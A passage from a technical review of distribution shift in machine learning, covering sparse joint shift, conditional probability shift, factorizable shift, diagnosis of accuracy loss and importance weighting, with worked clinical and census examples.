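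Suppose a cloudy area appears on the scans of 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones at each of two source hospitals. A scanner mark appears on the scans of 90% of ill patients at the first hospital and 30% at the second. A penalty on differences in p(z|y) between the hospitals removes the mark from the representation z and keeps the cloudy area. Both hospitals have labels, so the penalty compares ill patients with ill patients, and it would increase if the representations of ill and healthy patients were swapped at one hospital.

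Extending this to the target still requires an assumption. If both source hospitals use the old scanner and the target hospital uses the new one, the cloudy area could appear on 20% of healthy patients' scans there. The hospital would again overestimate prevalence, and the problem would not be detectable from the source data. Using source hospitals with more varied equipment would make this problem less likely, but the penalty would then discard more features, including some that would have been useful in the target.

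Wu and colleagues propose three uses for CICs, assuming that the user has identified them correctly:

- A classifier built on CICs can supply the class ratios, which the user then applies in training.
- The same classifier can expose failures in other models. If it is wrong about 10% of target patients and another model disagrees with it about 40%, the other model must be wrong about at least 30%. The user can estimate the 10% from source error rates and the class ratios. A model that had swapped the classes would disagree with the CIC classifier about nearly everyone.
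- An alignment method can match its features jointly with the CICs. This makes it less likely to rely on a feature whose correlation with the label is reversed in the target.

The second use is the most valuable for judging an existing correction, because it can reveal a bad match without target labels. A small disagreement between the models proves less, since both may be wrong about the same patients.

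### Doing without the representation

In his 2026 paper, Tasche suggests that a user who believes in GLS may not need to learn a representation at all. Suppose z satisfies GLS and keeps all the information in x about the label, in both source and target. Then p(y|x) equals p(y|z) in each population. Label shift in z makes p_t(y|z) proportional to w(y) · p_s(y|z), so p_t(y|x) must be proportional to w(y) · p_s(y|x). This is the ordinary prior reweighting formula applied to the original inputs, even though p(x|y) may have changed. (The shift in x is then a factorizable joint shift, or FJS, one of the models in the next section.)

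EM can estimate the ratios in this case because it uses each input only through the source probabilities p_s(y|x). Here those probabilities depend only on z, and label shift holds for z. The user needs a calibrated source model but doesn't need an alignment penalty and doesn't have to know what z is.

The argument requires that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. A shift between computer-generated and real images violates this, and such shifts are a main reason for wanting GLS. The argument also fails if GLS holds only after the network discards a feature that predicts the label in the source, such as the mark from a portable scanner used mostly for very ill patients. The source model's probabilities then depend on the mark, and no set of class ratios will remove its influence. Tasche expects the information condition to hold at least approximately, because representation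 learning is meant to preserve predictive power. The user can check this only on source data.

Tasche also extends the analysis to labels that are not classes, such as the size of an insurance claim. The definition of GLS stays the same, but the ratios become a function over all possible values of y, and the target inputs may not determine that function. In one example, the label follows a bell curve in the source, and a two-valued feature takes its first value 16% of the time in the source and 40% in the target. Tasche ran a general version of EM from three starting distributions. Each run reproduced the 40% almost exactly, but the three estimates of the label's distribution clearly differed.

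## Sparse joint shift and other models of simultaneous change

In GLS, a network learns which part of the input has kept its distribution within each class. Other models restrict how the recorded features themselves can change. These models suit tabular data better than images, where a new scanner can alter almost every pixel.

The clinic that predicts flu from coughs shows what such a model can add. It could not tell from its cough rate of 50% whether the cause was an outbreak, new booking rules or wildfire smoke. Suppose it again records fever, which affects 70% of patients with flu and 10% of the others, whether or not they cough. If the cause of the extra coughs has not altered these two rates, the share of coughing patients with a fever reveals how many of them have flu:

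| Cause | Coughing patients with a fever | Implied chance of flu for a coughing patient |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak (label shift) | 58% | 80% |
| New booking rules (covariate shift) | 28% | 31% |
| Smoke (neither) | 20% | 16% |

The last column is the fever rate minus 0.10, divided by 0.60, and it is correct in every row. The clinic no longer has to choose between label shift and covariate shift, but it must assume that fever is as common as before among coughing patients with flu and among coughing patients without flu.

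### Labels and a few features change together

Chen and colleagues call this assumption sparse joint shift (SJS). Let v be the few features that may shift and r the remaining ones. SJS holds if

p_s(r | v, y) = p_t(r | v, y)

so that labels and the features in v can change together in any way, while the other features keep their distribution given these. The ratio of target to source then simplifies to

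p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y) = p_t(v, y) / p_s(v, y)

which depends only on the label and a few features, however many features the input has.

If v is empty, SJS is label shift. SJS also includes sparse covariate shift, in which the distribution of v changes but the distribution of everything else given v does not. The booking rules are an example, because they select patients by cough alone. Selecting patients by a combination of cough and fever would still cause covariate shift, but generally not SJS with a single shifted feature. *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2023) proves that some covariate shifts are not SJS unless v contains all the information about the label. It also widens the definition so that v can be a function of the features, such as the number of symptoms a patient has.

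### Why the shift has to be sparse

If the clinic knows which features belong in v, it can treat SJS as a separate label shift for each value of v. The remaining features, r, must then distinguish the classes, which means that at each value of v, the distributions of r in the different classes must be linearly independent (none is a weighted combination of the others). With two classes, they only need to differ. The example meets this condition because fever is more common with flu than without it, both among patients who cough and among those who don't.

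The condition is stricter if the clinic doesn't know which features have shifted. Suppose smoke is the true cause, so 10% of patients have flu. Per 1,000 patients, 98 have both symptoms, 402 have only a cough, 62 have only a fever and 438 have neither. If the clinic assumes that cough has shifted, it correctly estimates a prevalence of 10%. If it instead assumes that fever has shifted and that coughs are as common as before among patients with the same fever and flu status, it estimates 50%. This explanation also matches all four counts exactly. It would be true if there had been an outbreak and many flu patients had taken medicine for their fever before the appointment, which lowered their fever rate from 70% to 22%.

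A third symptom can distinguish the two cases. If muscle pain affects 60% of patients with flu and 10% of the others, and neither smoke nor medicine changes these rates, 15% of patients will have muscle pain in the first case and 35% in the second.

Chen and colleagues prove the general result for shifts in at most m of the d features. A rival explanation can involve a different set of m features, so identifying the shift requires that the features outside both sets separate the classes. The two sets can contain 2m features together, so once m reaches half of d, they can cover the whole input and leave no features to separate the classes. Identifying the shift from unlabelled data therefore requires assuming that fewer than half of the features have shifted.

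Tasche gives a more intuitive version for two classes, in which the full set of features must predict the label better than the shifted features alone. He states this for the population as a whole, but his proof requires it at every value of the shifted features. For example, if symptoms did not help predict infection in the young, the infection rate among them would remain unknown, no matter how informative symptoms were in the old.

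### How SEES finds the weights

Chen and colleagues built an estimator called SEES (shift estimation and explanation under SJS). It looks for a weight w(v, y) that makes the source inputs look like the target inputs, by minimising

distance between p_t(x) and Σ_y w(v, y) · p_s(x, y)

over all weights that depend on at most m features. The average of (w − 1) times the loss over the source examples is then an estimate of how much the model's performance has changed. SEES also reports the features in v as an explanation of the shift.

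The estimator has two versions. SEES-c, for continuous features, maximises

average over target inputs of log Σ_y w(v, y) · p_s(y|x)

minus a penalty that discourages the weight from depending on many features. (The published formula adds the penalty, which would have the opposite effect.) With a weight that depended only on the label, this would be the objective that EM maximises for label shift. SEES-c likewise relies on the model for p_s(y|x), so it needs good source probabilities.

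SEES-d, which handles discrete features, tries every set of m features. For each set, it uses least squares to find the weights that best reproduce how often the model's predictions occur together with small groups of features in the target. It keeps the set with the best fit. Chen and colleagues prove that, if exactly m features have shifted and the model's predictions separate the classes well enough, SEES-d finds the right set with high probability in a large sample. The error of its weights then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

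Tasche points out that SEES-d's search scores each candidate set on a different collection of feature groups, so the scores may not be comparable when no set fits perfectly. For a set chosen in advance, he suggests the simpler method of applying the confusion-matrix correction separately at each value of v.

### A COVID-19 variant that is worse for the old

Chen and colleagues tested SEES on Israeli records of COVID-19 tests from January 2022, where the task was to predict a positive result. They drew equal numbers of old and young people. In the source, 40% of each group tested positive. In the target, they raised this to 80% of the old and 50% of the young, as if a new variant affected old people more. Overall positivity rose from 40% to 65%, which gives these weights:

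| | Old, positive | Old, negative | Young, positive | Young, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of age group, source | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of age group, target | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| True weight | 2.00 | 0.33 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Label-shift weight | 1.63 | 0.58 | 1.63 | 0.58 |

The last row assumes the user knows the correct overall positivity. Even then, prior reweighting multiplies everyone's odds of a positive test by 2.8, whereas the right factor is 6 for the old and 1.5 for the young.

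The inputs gave little hint that age was involved. The age distribution was the same in both samples, while the frequencies of most other features changed because more people were infected. A user who compared the features one at a time would have suspected nearly everything except age. SEES-d identified age correctly, and its estimate of the change in the model's accuracy was close:

| Method | Estimated accuracy gap (true gap 15.5%) | Mean squared error of the weights |
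|---|---|---|
| SEES-d | 16.7% | 0.002 |
| SEES-c | 18.4% | 0.003 |
| Confusion matrix (label shift) | 26.3% | 0.144 |
| Importance weighting (covariate shift) | 1.6% | 0.573 |

Importance weighting produced less accurate weights than setting every weight to 1, which would have given a mean squared error of 0.354. It kept the source's p(y|x), so it missed nearly all of the change.

The label-shift method erred in the other direction, mostly because it overestimated overall positivity. Its weights correspond to a positivity of about 76%, but the correct figure was 65%. For any method that weights only by label, the estimated gap is proportional to the estimated change in positivity, so the correct figure would have given a gap of about 18%.

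Differences between age groups can cause such an overestimate. Suppose a classifier flags 70% of infected old people, 40% of infected young people and 10% of uninfected people of any age. In the target, it flags 58% of the old and 25% of the young, or 41.5% overall. In the source, it flags 55% of infected people on average, so the usual correction gives (0.415 − 0.10) / (0.55 − 0.10) = 70%. This is too high because more of the infected people are old in the target than in the source, and the classifier detects infection more often in old people. Correcting each age group separately gives the correct rates, (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 80% for the old and (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.30 = 50% for the young.

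SEES-d was less stable than its single estimate suggests. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment 200 times, its estimated gap had a variance of 0.0033, or a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The standard deviation was under 2 points for the label-shift method and about 0.4 points for SEES-c. A standard deviation of 6 points is large when the true gap is 15.5 points, although Chen and colleagues describe all these variances as small.

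### Results on real shifts and the cost of flexibility

In the COVID-19 experiment, SJS held by construction. Chen and colleagues also used US census records, where nobody controlled the shift. They trained a model on one state and estimated its accuracy in another, or did the same with different years in Iowa. The typical errors in the estimated accuracy gap (root mean squares, in percentage points) were:

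| Task | Shift between | SEES-c | SEES-d | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | States | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | States | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Health insurance | Years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES-c was the most accurate on all three tasks, and SEES-d beat the label-shift method on two of them. These results are the best evidence that SJS is a useful approximation outside simulations. However, the comparison leaves out the simplest estimate, that accuracy has not changed, so it doesn't show how much a user gains over making no correction.

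When only the class frequencies changed, both versions of SEES did slightly worse than the label-shift method, which has fewer quantities to estimate. In the example with two age groups, the overall positivity estimated from 1,000 target patients would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points with the usual correction and 3.7 with separate corrections for each age group, counting only sampling error in the target. The estimate for the young would have a standard error of 6.5 points, because the classifier detects few of their infections. A user who is unsure whether age matters therefore loses little accuracy in the overall figure by allowing for it, but the figures for each group call for more caution.

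Estimation gets harder as more features shift. In a test where three features had shifted along with the labels, SEES-d's error changed little when the user set m, the assumed number of shifted features, anywhere from 2 to 5. The error grew outside that range, because too small an m excludes the correct weights and too large an m lets too many explanations fit the data.

### Conditional probability shift

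SEES estimates how well an existing model will perform, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to build better models under SJS. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, correct the predictions themselves. They start from SJS but exclude the case where only the distribution of v changes, because p(y|x) then stays the same and the predictions need no correction. In the remaining cases, which they call conditional probability shift (CPS), p(y|v) changes, p(r|v, y) stays fixed, and the distribution of v may also change.

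The main example is a disease that becomes more common in the old and less common in the young. If the two age groups are equally large, overall prevalence stays at 30%. Both class ratios are then 1, so prior reweighting changes nothing, even when the user knows the target class frequencies exactly.

Suppose the disease causes a symptom in 80% of sick people, and 20% of healthy people have it too, at any age. The chance that someone with the symptom is sick changes as follows:

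| | Risk, source | Risk, target | Chance of disease given the symptom, source | Chance of disease given the symptom, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 40% | 50% | 73% | 80% |
| 40 or under | 20% | 10% | 50% | 31% |
| Everyone | 30% | 30% | 63% | 63% |

The symptom rate is 38% both before and after the shift, so a test comparing overall symptom rates would not detect the shift. But the rate rises from 44% to 50% among the old and falls from 32% to 26% among the young, and we can infer the new risks from these changes.

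The correction is a group-by-group version of prior reweighting:

p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x) · [p_t(y|v) / p_s(y|v)], rescaled to sum to one over the classes

For an old person, the formula multiplies the odds of disease by (0.5 / 0.4) / (0.5 / 0.6) = 1.5. For a young person, the factor is (0.1 / 0.2) / (0.9 / 0.8) ≈ 0.44. The formula doesn't use the frequency of each age group, so the user doesn't have to estimate it.

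The user can estimate p_s(y|v) from source labels but has no labels for p_t(y|v). Teisseyre and Mielniczuk therefore extend EM:

1. Fit a logistic regression of the label on v in the source, and use it as a starting point for the target.
2. Correct the model's probabilities for every target patient with the formula above.
3. Refit the target's logistic regression, using the corrected probabilities in place of labels.
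4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Each round fits the target inputs at least as well as the one before, though the procedure may not reach the best fit. When v is a single yes-or-no feature, step 3 averages the corrected probabilities in each group, so the method is the same as running ordinary EM on each group. The regression is useful when v contains several features and some combinations of them are rare.

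### Tests on intensive-care records

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk tested the method on the records of 33,166 intensive-care patients in the MIMIC database. They predicted four kinds of disease from 308 features, mostly laboratory readings. They sampled the source so that a disease was equally common in patients under and over 60. In the target, they kept its frequency the same in the younger group and raised it in the older one. The results below give the balanced accuracy of logistic regression when the frequency in the older group rises from 10% to 60%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy among sick patients and the accuracy among healthy patients, so guessing scores 50%.

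| Disease | Uncorrected | Label shift (confusion matrix) | Label shift (EM) | SEES | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease | 52.8% | 61.9% | 62.2% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Diabetes | 57.9% | 68.6% | 66.5% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| Kidney disease | 65.2% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| Fluid disorders | 51.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 64.2% | 73.6% |

Both label-shift methods helped, because overall prevalence had risen, but the methods that allowed for age did better on every disease. CPS outperformed SEES most clearly when the disease was rare in the source. When the source prevalence was 20% and the rise was 50 or 70 percentage points, SEES did slightly better on all four diseases. SEES also usually did slightly better when the underlying model was a neural network, although CPS's probabilities were closer in most cases to those of a model trained on target labels.

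Much of the gain may come from age alone. If the two age groups were equally large, flagging every patient over 60 and ignoring the laboratory readings would give a balanced accuracy of about 77%. This is higher than the CPS results for lung disease and fluid disorders, and about the same as its result for diabetes. The method had to discover from unlabelled data that older patients had become sicker, which is the hard part, but the experiment provides less evidence of how well it combines that knowledge with the other features.

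All these tests used shifts designed to satisfy CPS. Prevalence also rose in every MIMIC target, so the evidence for the case where it stays the same comes from simulated data, where the CPS method clearly outperformed the label-shift methods. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk list how to select v from data and how small violations of the assumption affect the results as open problems.

### Factorizable joint shift

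SJS lets the odds of disease change by a different factor in each group. Factorizable joint shift (FJS) goes back to a single factor for everyone but lets the whole input distribution change as well. It assumes that

p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y) = b(x) · c(y)

for some functions b and c. If c is constant, this is covariate shift, and if b is constant, it is label shift.

Tasche (2026) shows that every FJS amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, suppose an outbreak first raises the prevalence of flu among people who want an appointment from 10% to 25%. Of these people, 35% cough, and a coughing person has a 57% chance of flu. The clinic then reserves half its appointments for people who cough. This doesn't change anyone's chance of flu given their symptoms, but it raises the prevalence among patients to 32%.

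The clinic cannot recover these steps from its inputs. The earlier example that weighted patients by one factor for coughing and another for flu was an FJS, and for every flu factor, some cough factor reproduced the cough rate. Recording more symptoms could resolve this kind of ambiguity under SJS but not under FJS, because under FJS, for any positive c, some b reproduces the target inputs exactly, however detailed they are.

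Knowing the prevalence from another source does help. Tasche notes that with two classes, the input distribution and the class frequencies together determine a unique FJS. He suggests finding it by alternately adjusting b to match the inputs and c to match the class frequencies, though he has no general proof that this converges. If a laboratory survey showed that 32% of the clinic's patients had flu, the method would give a coughing patient the correct 57% chance of having it. Prior reweighting with the same prevalence would give 66%, because it attributes the whole rise to the outbreak, when the booking rules caused part of it.

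Another option is to restrict FJS so that c(y) equals the true class ratio. EM can then estimate the ratios, and the corrected predictions are the same as under label shift. So even if the target inputs don't quite match any mixture of the source classes, prior reweighting may still give correct predictions, provided the mismatch is a covariate shift that meets the restriction. The user has to assume this restriction too. With cough as the only input, the restriction allows only label shift, so the clinic would estimate a prevalence of 50%.

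### What each model can and cannot see

All of these models can be compared by how they let a patient's odds of disease change, given the patient's recorded features:

| Assumption | Change in the odds | What the user needs besides source labels and target inputs | Example of a change it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | None | Source examples of every kind of target input | An outbreak |
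| Label shift | Same factor for everyone, set by the class ratios | Inputs that distinguish the classes | Smoke that causes coughs |
| SJS and CPS | One factor for each value of v | Other features that distinguish the classes at each value of v, and either a known v or a sparse shift | A second virus with the same symptoms as flu |
| FJS | Same factor for everyone, not set by the class ratios alone | Target class frequencies, or a further restriction | A variant that affects the old more |

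SJS fails with the second virus because the virus changes how common fever is among coughing patients without flu. In the earlier example, where 10% of patients had flu and 40% had the new virus, the fever rate among coughing patients would be 58%, the same as in an outbreak, so the clinic would conclude that a coughing patient had an 80% chance of flu. The true chance was 16%.

A good fit to the target inputs doesn't show that a model is right. Tasche proves that if SJS holds for one set of features, it also holds for every larger set, so adding features to v never worsens the best possible fit. Covariate shift fits any inputs that the source covers, and with two classes FJS can fit them with any class frequencies. A poor fit is more informative. If the features outside v take more distinct combinations of values than there are classes, SJS imposes more equations than unknowns, so the data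 can contradict it.

Tasche also describes a comparison that can help someone unsure whether to assume SJS or covariate shift. The clinic checks, without using labels, whether the remaining features have the same distribution as before at each value of v. Under the booking rules, for example, 28% of coughing patients and 12% of the others would have a fever, as in the source. If the distributions match and the remaining features distinguish the classes, either both assumptions hold or neither does. A clinic that was confident in one of them could then keep its old probabilities. If the distributions differ, at most one assumption can hold, provided that no combination of symptoms rules out either class. In the COVID-19 example they would differ, because symptoms became more common among both the old and the young. A user who trusted SJS with age as the shifted feature could then reject covariate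 shift without any target labels.

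## Choosing a correction and checking that it helps

Someone who suspects a shift has to turn these tests, corrections and models into a decision. A sensible order is:

1. Check whether the data pipeline has started to record the inputs differently.
2. Test the candidate types of shift.
3. Find out which change is costing accuracy.
4. Choose a remedy for that change.
5. Compare the remedy with the uncorrected model on labelled target cases.

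Checking the pipeline comes first because a recording fault can look like a real change in the population. The last step matters because any earlier step can go wrong.

### Recording faults

Suppose the clinic's form used to ask about coughs lasting more than three days and now asks about any cough. The recorded cough rate could rise from 26% to 50% without any change in the patients. Anyone who compared the two forms would see the reason, but no statistical test on the cough rate would reveal it.

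Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, found a fault like this while studying a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The model lost 6.1 points of accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population. Their method searches for variables that could explain such a loss. The number of emergency visits ranked highest for both the change in inputs and the change in p(y|x), and the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After correcting the extraction, they no longer found a subgroup with a significant loss of accuracy from changed inputs. They suggest that when a variable appears as an explanation for both kinds of change, its definition may have changed.

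Some data faults are not worth repairing. Leest and colleagues added five faults to twelve weeks of data for their churn model. To estimate what each repair would gain, they reproduced the faults in weighted reference data, as described earlier, and scored the model with and without the fault being repaired. In week 6, a failed join had removed many users' profiles, but restoring them would have gained little. Correcting a changed list of payment types would have gained the most. In week 12, replacing out-of-date activity records would have lowered F1, because the loss in recall would have outweighed the gain in precision. The estimates also did not reflect a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled. The added faults had not caused this fall, so an operator who has repaired every known fault still has to look for a shift in the population.

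### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

If no fault explains the shift, the tests described earlier can narrow down its type, but they don't measure how much each change reduces the model's performance. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure this with a labelled target sample, which must be large enough to evaluate a model but not necessarily to train one.

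To isolate the effect of a change in p(y|x), we have to compare the model's errors in source and target at the same inputs. This is possible only for inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution,

s(x) ∝ p_s(x) · p_t(x) / [p_s(x) + p_t(x)]

which is high where an input is common in both populations. Let L_s(x) and L_t(x) again be the expected losses at x under the source's and the target's label probabilities. The change in loss from source to target is then the sum of three terms:

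- **Harder shared cases:** the average of L_s over s minus its average over p_s. This is positive if the target has more of the cases that the model already found difficult.
- **Changed p(y|x):** the average of L_t − L_s over s.
- **Unfamiliar cases:** the average of L_t over p_t minus its average over s. This is positive if the model does badly on inputs that are common in the target and rare or absent in the source.

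To estimate the averages over s, the user trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size, the user then weights each source example by its predicted probability of coming from the target, and each target example by its predicted probability of coming from the source. These weights cannot exceed 1, so a few examples are less likely to dominate the averages than with importance weights.

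In the clinic, 36% of the shared distribution coughs. The error of the unchanged rule, which diagnoses nobody with flu, splits as follows, in percentage points:

| Cause | Source error | Harder shared cases | Changed p(y\|x) | Unfamiliar cases | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 10 | +3 | +29 | +8 | 50 |
| New booking rules | 10 | +3 | 0 | +4 | 17 |
| Smoke | 10 | +3 | −5 | +2 | 10 |

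With smoke, the changes cancel and the error stays at 10%, so a clinic that tracked only the total error would miss them. The inputs are the same in the outbreak and under the booking rules, but the last term is twice as large in the outbreak because it uses the target's label probabilities. Cai and colleagues also warn that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

The split shows where the loss arises, but it doesn't replace the tests for the type of shift. A clinic that saw 29 points under "changed p(y|x)" might start collecting labels for a new model, even though prior reweighting would be enough if the cause were an outbreak. Cai and colleagues note that the same method works with y in place of x, which measures the loss from changed class frequencies. But the unchanged rule misclassifies every patient with flu and no one else, so this version would attribute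 any loss to class frequencies, even if the booking rules were the cause.

### Three employment models

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew the right answer.

| Source data | Main source of the loss | Remedy | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
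| West Virginia, with education left out (target: Maryland) | Changed p(y\|x) | Add education and retrain | 61% | 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under (target: all ages) | Unfamiliar cases | Collect data on all ages and retrain | 66% | 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under (target: all ages) | Changed inputs, with more of the loss on shared cases | Reweight the source and retrain | 69% | 80% |

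In the first case, people in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. The original model's inputs did not include education, so two people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education removed most of the problem, and the new model was still trained only on labels from West Virginia. Adding an input can cost much less than labelling enough people in Maryland to train a model there.

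The second and third cases both involve selection by age, but they need different remedies because only the third source contains older people to reweight. Cai and colleagues tested only the remedy that suited each diagnosis, so the cases show that the diagnoses were useful but not how much worse a wrong choice would have been.

They also used the method to find out why a correction had failed. The models classified land use in satellite images, with images from before 2013 as the source and images from 2016 onwards as the target. DANN, the alignment method, did no better than ordinary training. The researchers split each model's drop in accuracy using its internal features z in place of x. Compared with the ordinary model, DANN lost less accuracy to changes in p(z) but much more to changes in p(y|z). Theory predicts this failure for alignment, and a user with some target labels can check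 for it in the same way.

### Finding the affected people and features

An average can hide a large loss of accuracy in one subgroup. Singh and colleagues built SHIFT to detect such losses. The user sets the smallest subgroup size and the smallest loss that would matter. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test whether its loss is real. It does this once for changes in the inputs and once for changes in p(y|x). If it finds a subgroup, it then tests whether a shift in only a few variables could explain the loss.

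In the second round, a variable counts as a possible explanation if the test fails to reject it. With little data, nearly every variable would therefore look like an explanation. Singh and colleagues leave it to an expert to decide which explanations are real.

They applied SHIFT to a neural network that predicts who has public health insurance. Its accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average between Nebraska and Louisiana, and by 19.4 points in a subgroup containing half of the target. Demographic variables could explain the loss. They then compared updates by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random insured person above a random uninsured one:

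| Model | AUC in Louisiana | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 67.0–71.4% |
| Retrained for everyone on all variables | 73.0% | 71.0–75.0% |
| Updated only for the subgroup and demographic variables | 74.8% | 72.8–76.8% |

The targeted update did best, though its interval overlaps with that of full retraining. Retraining also made the model less accurate for some people. In a subgroup chosen because of this loss, the retrained model's AUC was 42%, compared with 66% for the targeted update. Both figures are very uncertain. The comparison also favours Singh and colleagues' method, because they don't show a subgroup chosen for the targeted update's failures.

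Such tests need a lot of data. In a simulation with 8,000 examples from each population, where p(y|x) changed in only one subgroup, SHIFT detected the change 56% of the time, compared with 26% for the better of two kernel tests.

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for features whose relation to the label has changed. Training a separate model on the target and comparing it with the source model would be unreliable when target labels are scarce, since both models contain errors. Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model h_s and learns only a correction to it:

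g(E_t[y|x]) = h_s(x) + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …

The function g puts the expected label on the same scale as the model's output, such as log-odds. A penalty on the sizes of the coefficients δ sets most of them to zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are the suspected sources of the shift. A stricter version adds a synthetic copy of each feature that is unrelated to the label once the real features are accounted for, and keeps a feature only if it contributes clearly more than its copy.

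The form of the correction also gives some evidence about the type of shift. In the flu outbreak, every patient's odds of flu rise by a factor of 9, whether or not they cough, so adding a constant to the log-odds is enough. With smoke, the odds fall for patients who cough and rise for the others, so the correction also needs a coefficient for cough.

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on medical records in which they had changed the effect of a few known features. They scored it by the probability that it ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one. The stricter version scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on three datasets, while the best competing method on each scored between 0.76 and 0.83. On hospital expenses, 100 target labels were enough for it to find more than half of the changed features, and with 500 it found over 85%.

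On the original records, where the shifts were natural, SGShift's corrections recovered 90% of the lost performance using less than a third of the features. Importance weighting recovered at most 15% and sometimes made the model worse. The comparison favored SGShift because it uses target labels and importance weighting does not, and Lyu and colleagues suspect that their samples were too small to estimate good weights. Still, the results suggest that changed inputs were not the main problem. The features that SGShift selects are also not necessarily the cause of the problem. If education were missing from the data, for example, SGShift might correct for income or occupation instead.

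### From findings to remedies

| Finding | Remedy | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline records an input differently | Repair it, then test again | The repair improves the measure that matters |
| Inputs changed and p(y\|x) did not; the loss is on shared cases | Importance weighting | The effective sample is large enough, and the model is too simple to fit every input well |
| The loss is on inputs that the source hardly covers | Label such inputs and retrain | Labels come from the missing groups |
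| Class frequencies changed and p(x\|y) did not | Prior reweighting | The model is calibrated, or its confusion matrix is reliable |
| Class frequencies changed differently in a few known groups | Prior reweighting within each group | Other features distinguish the classes in every group |
| p(y\|x) changed because an unrecorded variable did | Add the missing feature and retrain | p(y\|x) is stable once the model includes it |
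| p(y\|x) changed in one subgroup or through a few features | Update only that part of the model | Some hundreds of target labels |
| p(y\|x) changed widely | Collect new labels and retrain | Enough labels to train on, alone or with source data |
| The data shifted but accuracy did not fall | No correction | Labelled checks continue |

The last row is easy to overlook. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm designed not to go off during shifts that don't reduce performance.

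New labels are the most expensive remedy, but they may be needed when p(y|x) has changed. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) observes that, for tabular data, the source may then provide little information about the target. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares a change in class frequencies with a change in p(y|x), using a classifier of user requests that answers only when it is confident. When 30% of requests were outside its scope, its precision, the share of its answers that were right, fell to 75%. Reweighting with the true class frequencies raised precision to 94%, but the system then answered only 46% of requests. When p(y|x) changed and the inputs did not, input weights had nothing to correct. After a mild change of this kind, fresh labels brought precision back to 91%, but the system answered about half as often. After a change twice as severe,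 the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether.

### Weights learned from target labels

A user with a small labelled target sample can also keep the source data and learn weights for input and label together:

w(x, y) = p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y)

With these weights, the average source loss equals the target loss under any type of shift, provided that the source contains every combination of input and label found in the target. In *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) regard this as the method's practical advantage, because the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

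In an outbreak, the clinic's weights would be 5 for source patients with flu and 0.56 for the rest. With smoke, they would be 1 for patients with flu, 2.3 for those who cough without flu, and 0.67 for those with neither. But with only four kinds of patient, the clinic would have to estimate all four target shares to get the weights, and these shares already give the answer. Learned weights are useful when the input has many features and the model can learn things from the source data that the target sample is too small to show.

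Estimating such a ratio for images is hard, so dynamic importance weighting alternates between the weights and the model:

1. Take a batch of source examples and a batch of labelled target examples, and compute the current model's loss on each.
2. Choose source weights that make the weighted source losses resemble the target losses.
3. Update the model with the weighted source loss, then repeat with new batches.

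A second version compares the network's internal features within each class instead of the losses. In both, the weights change as the model learns.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the method faster in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*. The original solves step 2 exactly for every batch, although step 3 soon makes the solution out of date. The faster versions take only a few small steps towards the solution, starting from the previous weights. In one test, half of the clothing classes had a fiftieth as many source images as the others, and the target sample had 100 labelled images, ten per class. Training on those 100 images alone gave 65.6% accuracy. The original method reached 78.1% and took 23 seconds per pass through the data. Four faster versions reached 76.9% to 77.9% and took about 7 to 8 seconds per pass. The main results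 for this test leave out unweighted training, so they don't show the gain over an uncorrected model.

In a larger test, Fang and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept 20,000 correctly labelled images as the target sample. Training on the target sample alone gave 11.6% accuracy, unweighted training on the source gave 57.7%, and training with the faster weights gave between 63.3% and 65.9%. The original method was too slow to finish.

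Kumagai and colleagues add the loss on the target examples to the weighted source loss and cap the weights. In one experiment, they had 5,000 source examples, of which 20% to 40% had the wrong label, and between 20 and 200 correctly labelled target examples. Some of the average accuracies were:

| Data and shift | Source only | Target only | Both, unweighted | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
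| Digits, changed p(y\|x) | 55.4% | 81.0% | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| Photographs, changed p(y\|x) | 67.3% | 74.6% | 75.6% | 76.1% |
| Photographs, new kinds of input | 82.9% | 75.6% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| Diabetes survey, different ethnic groups | 72.3% | 67.6% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

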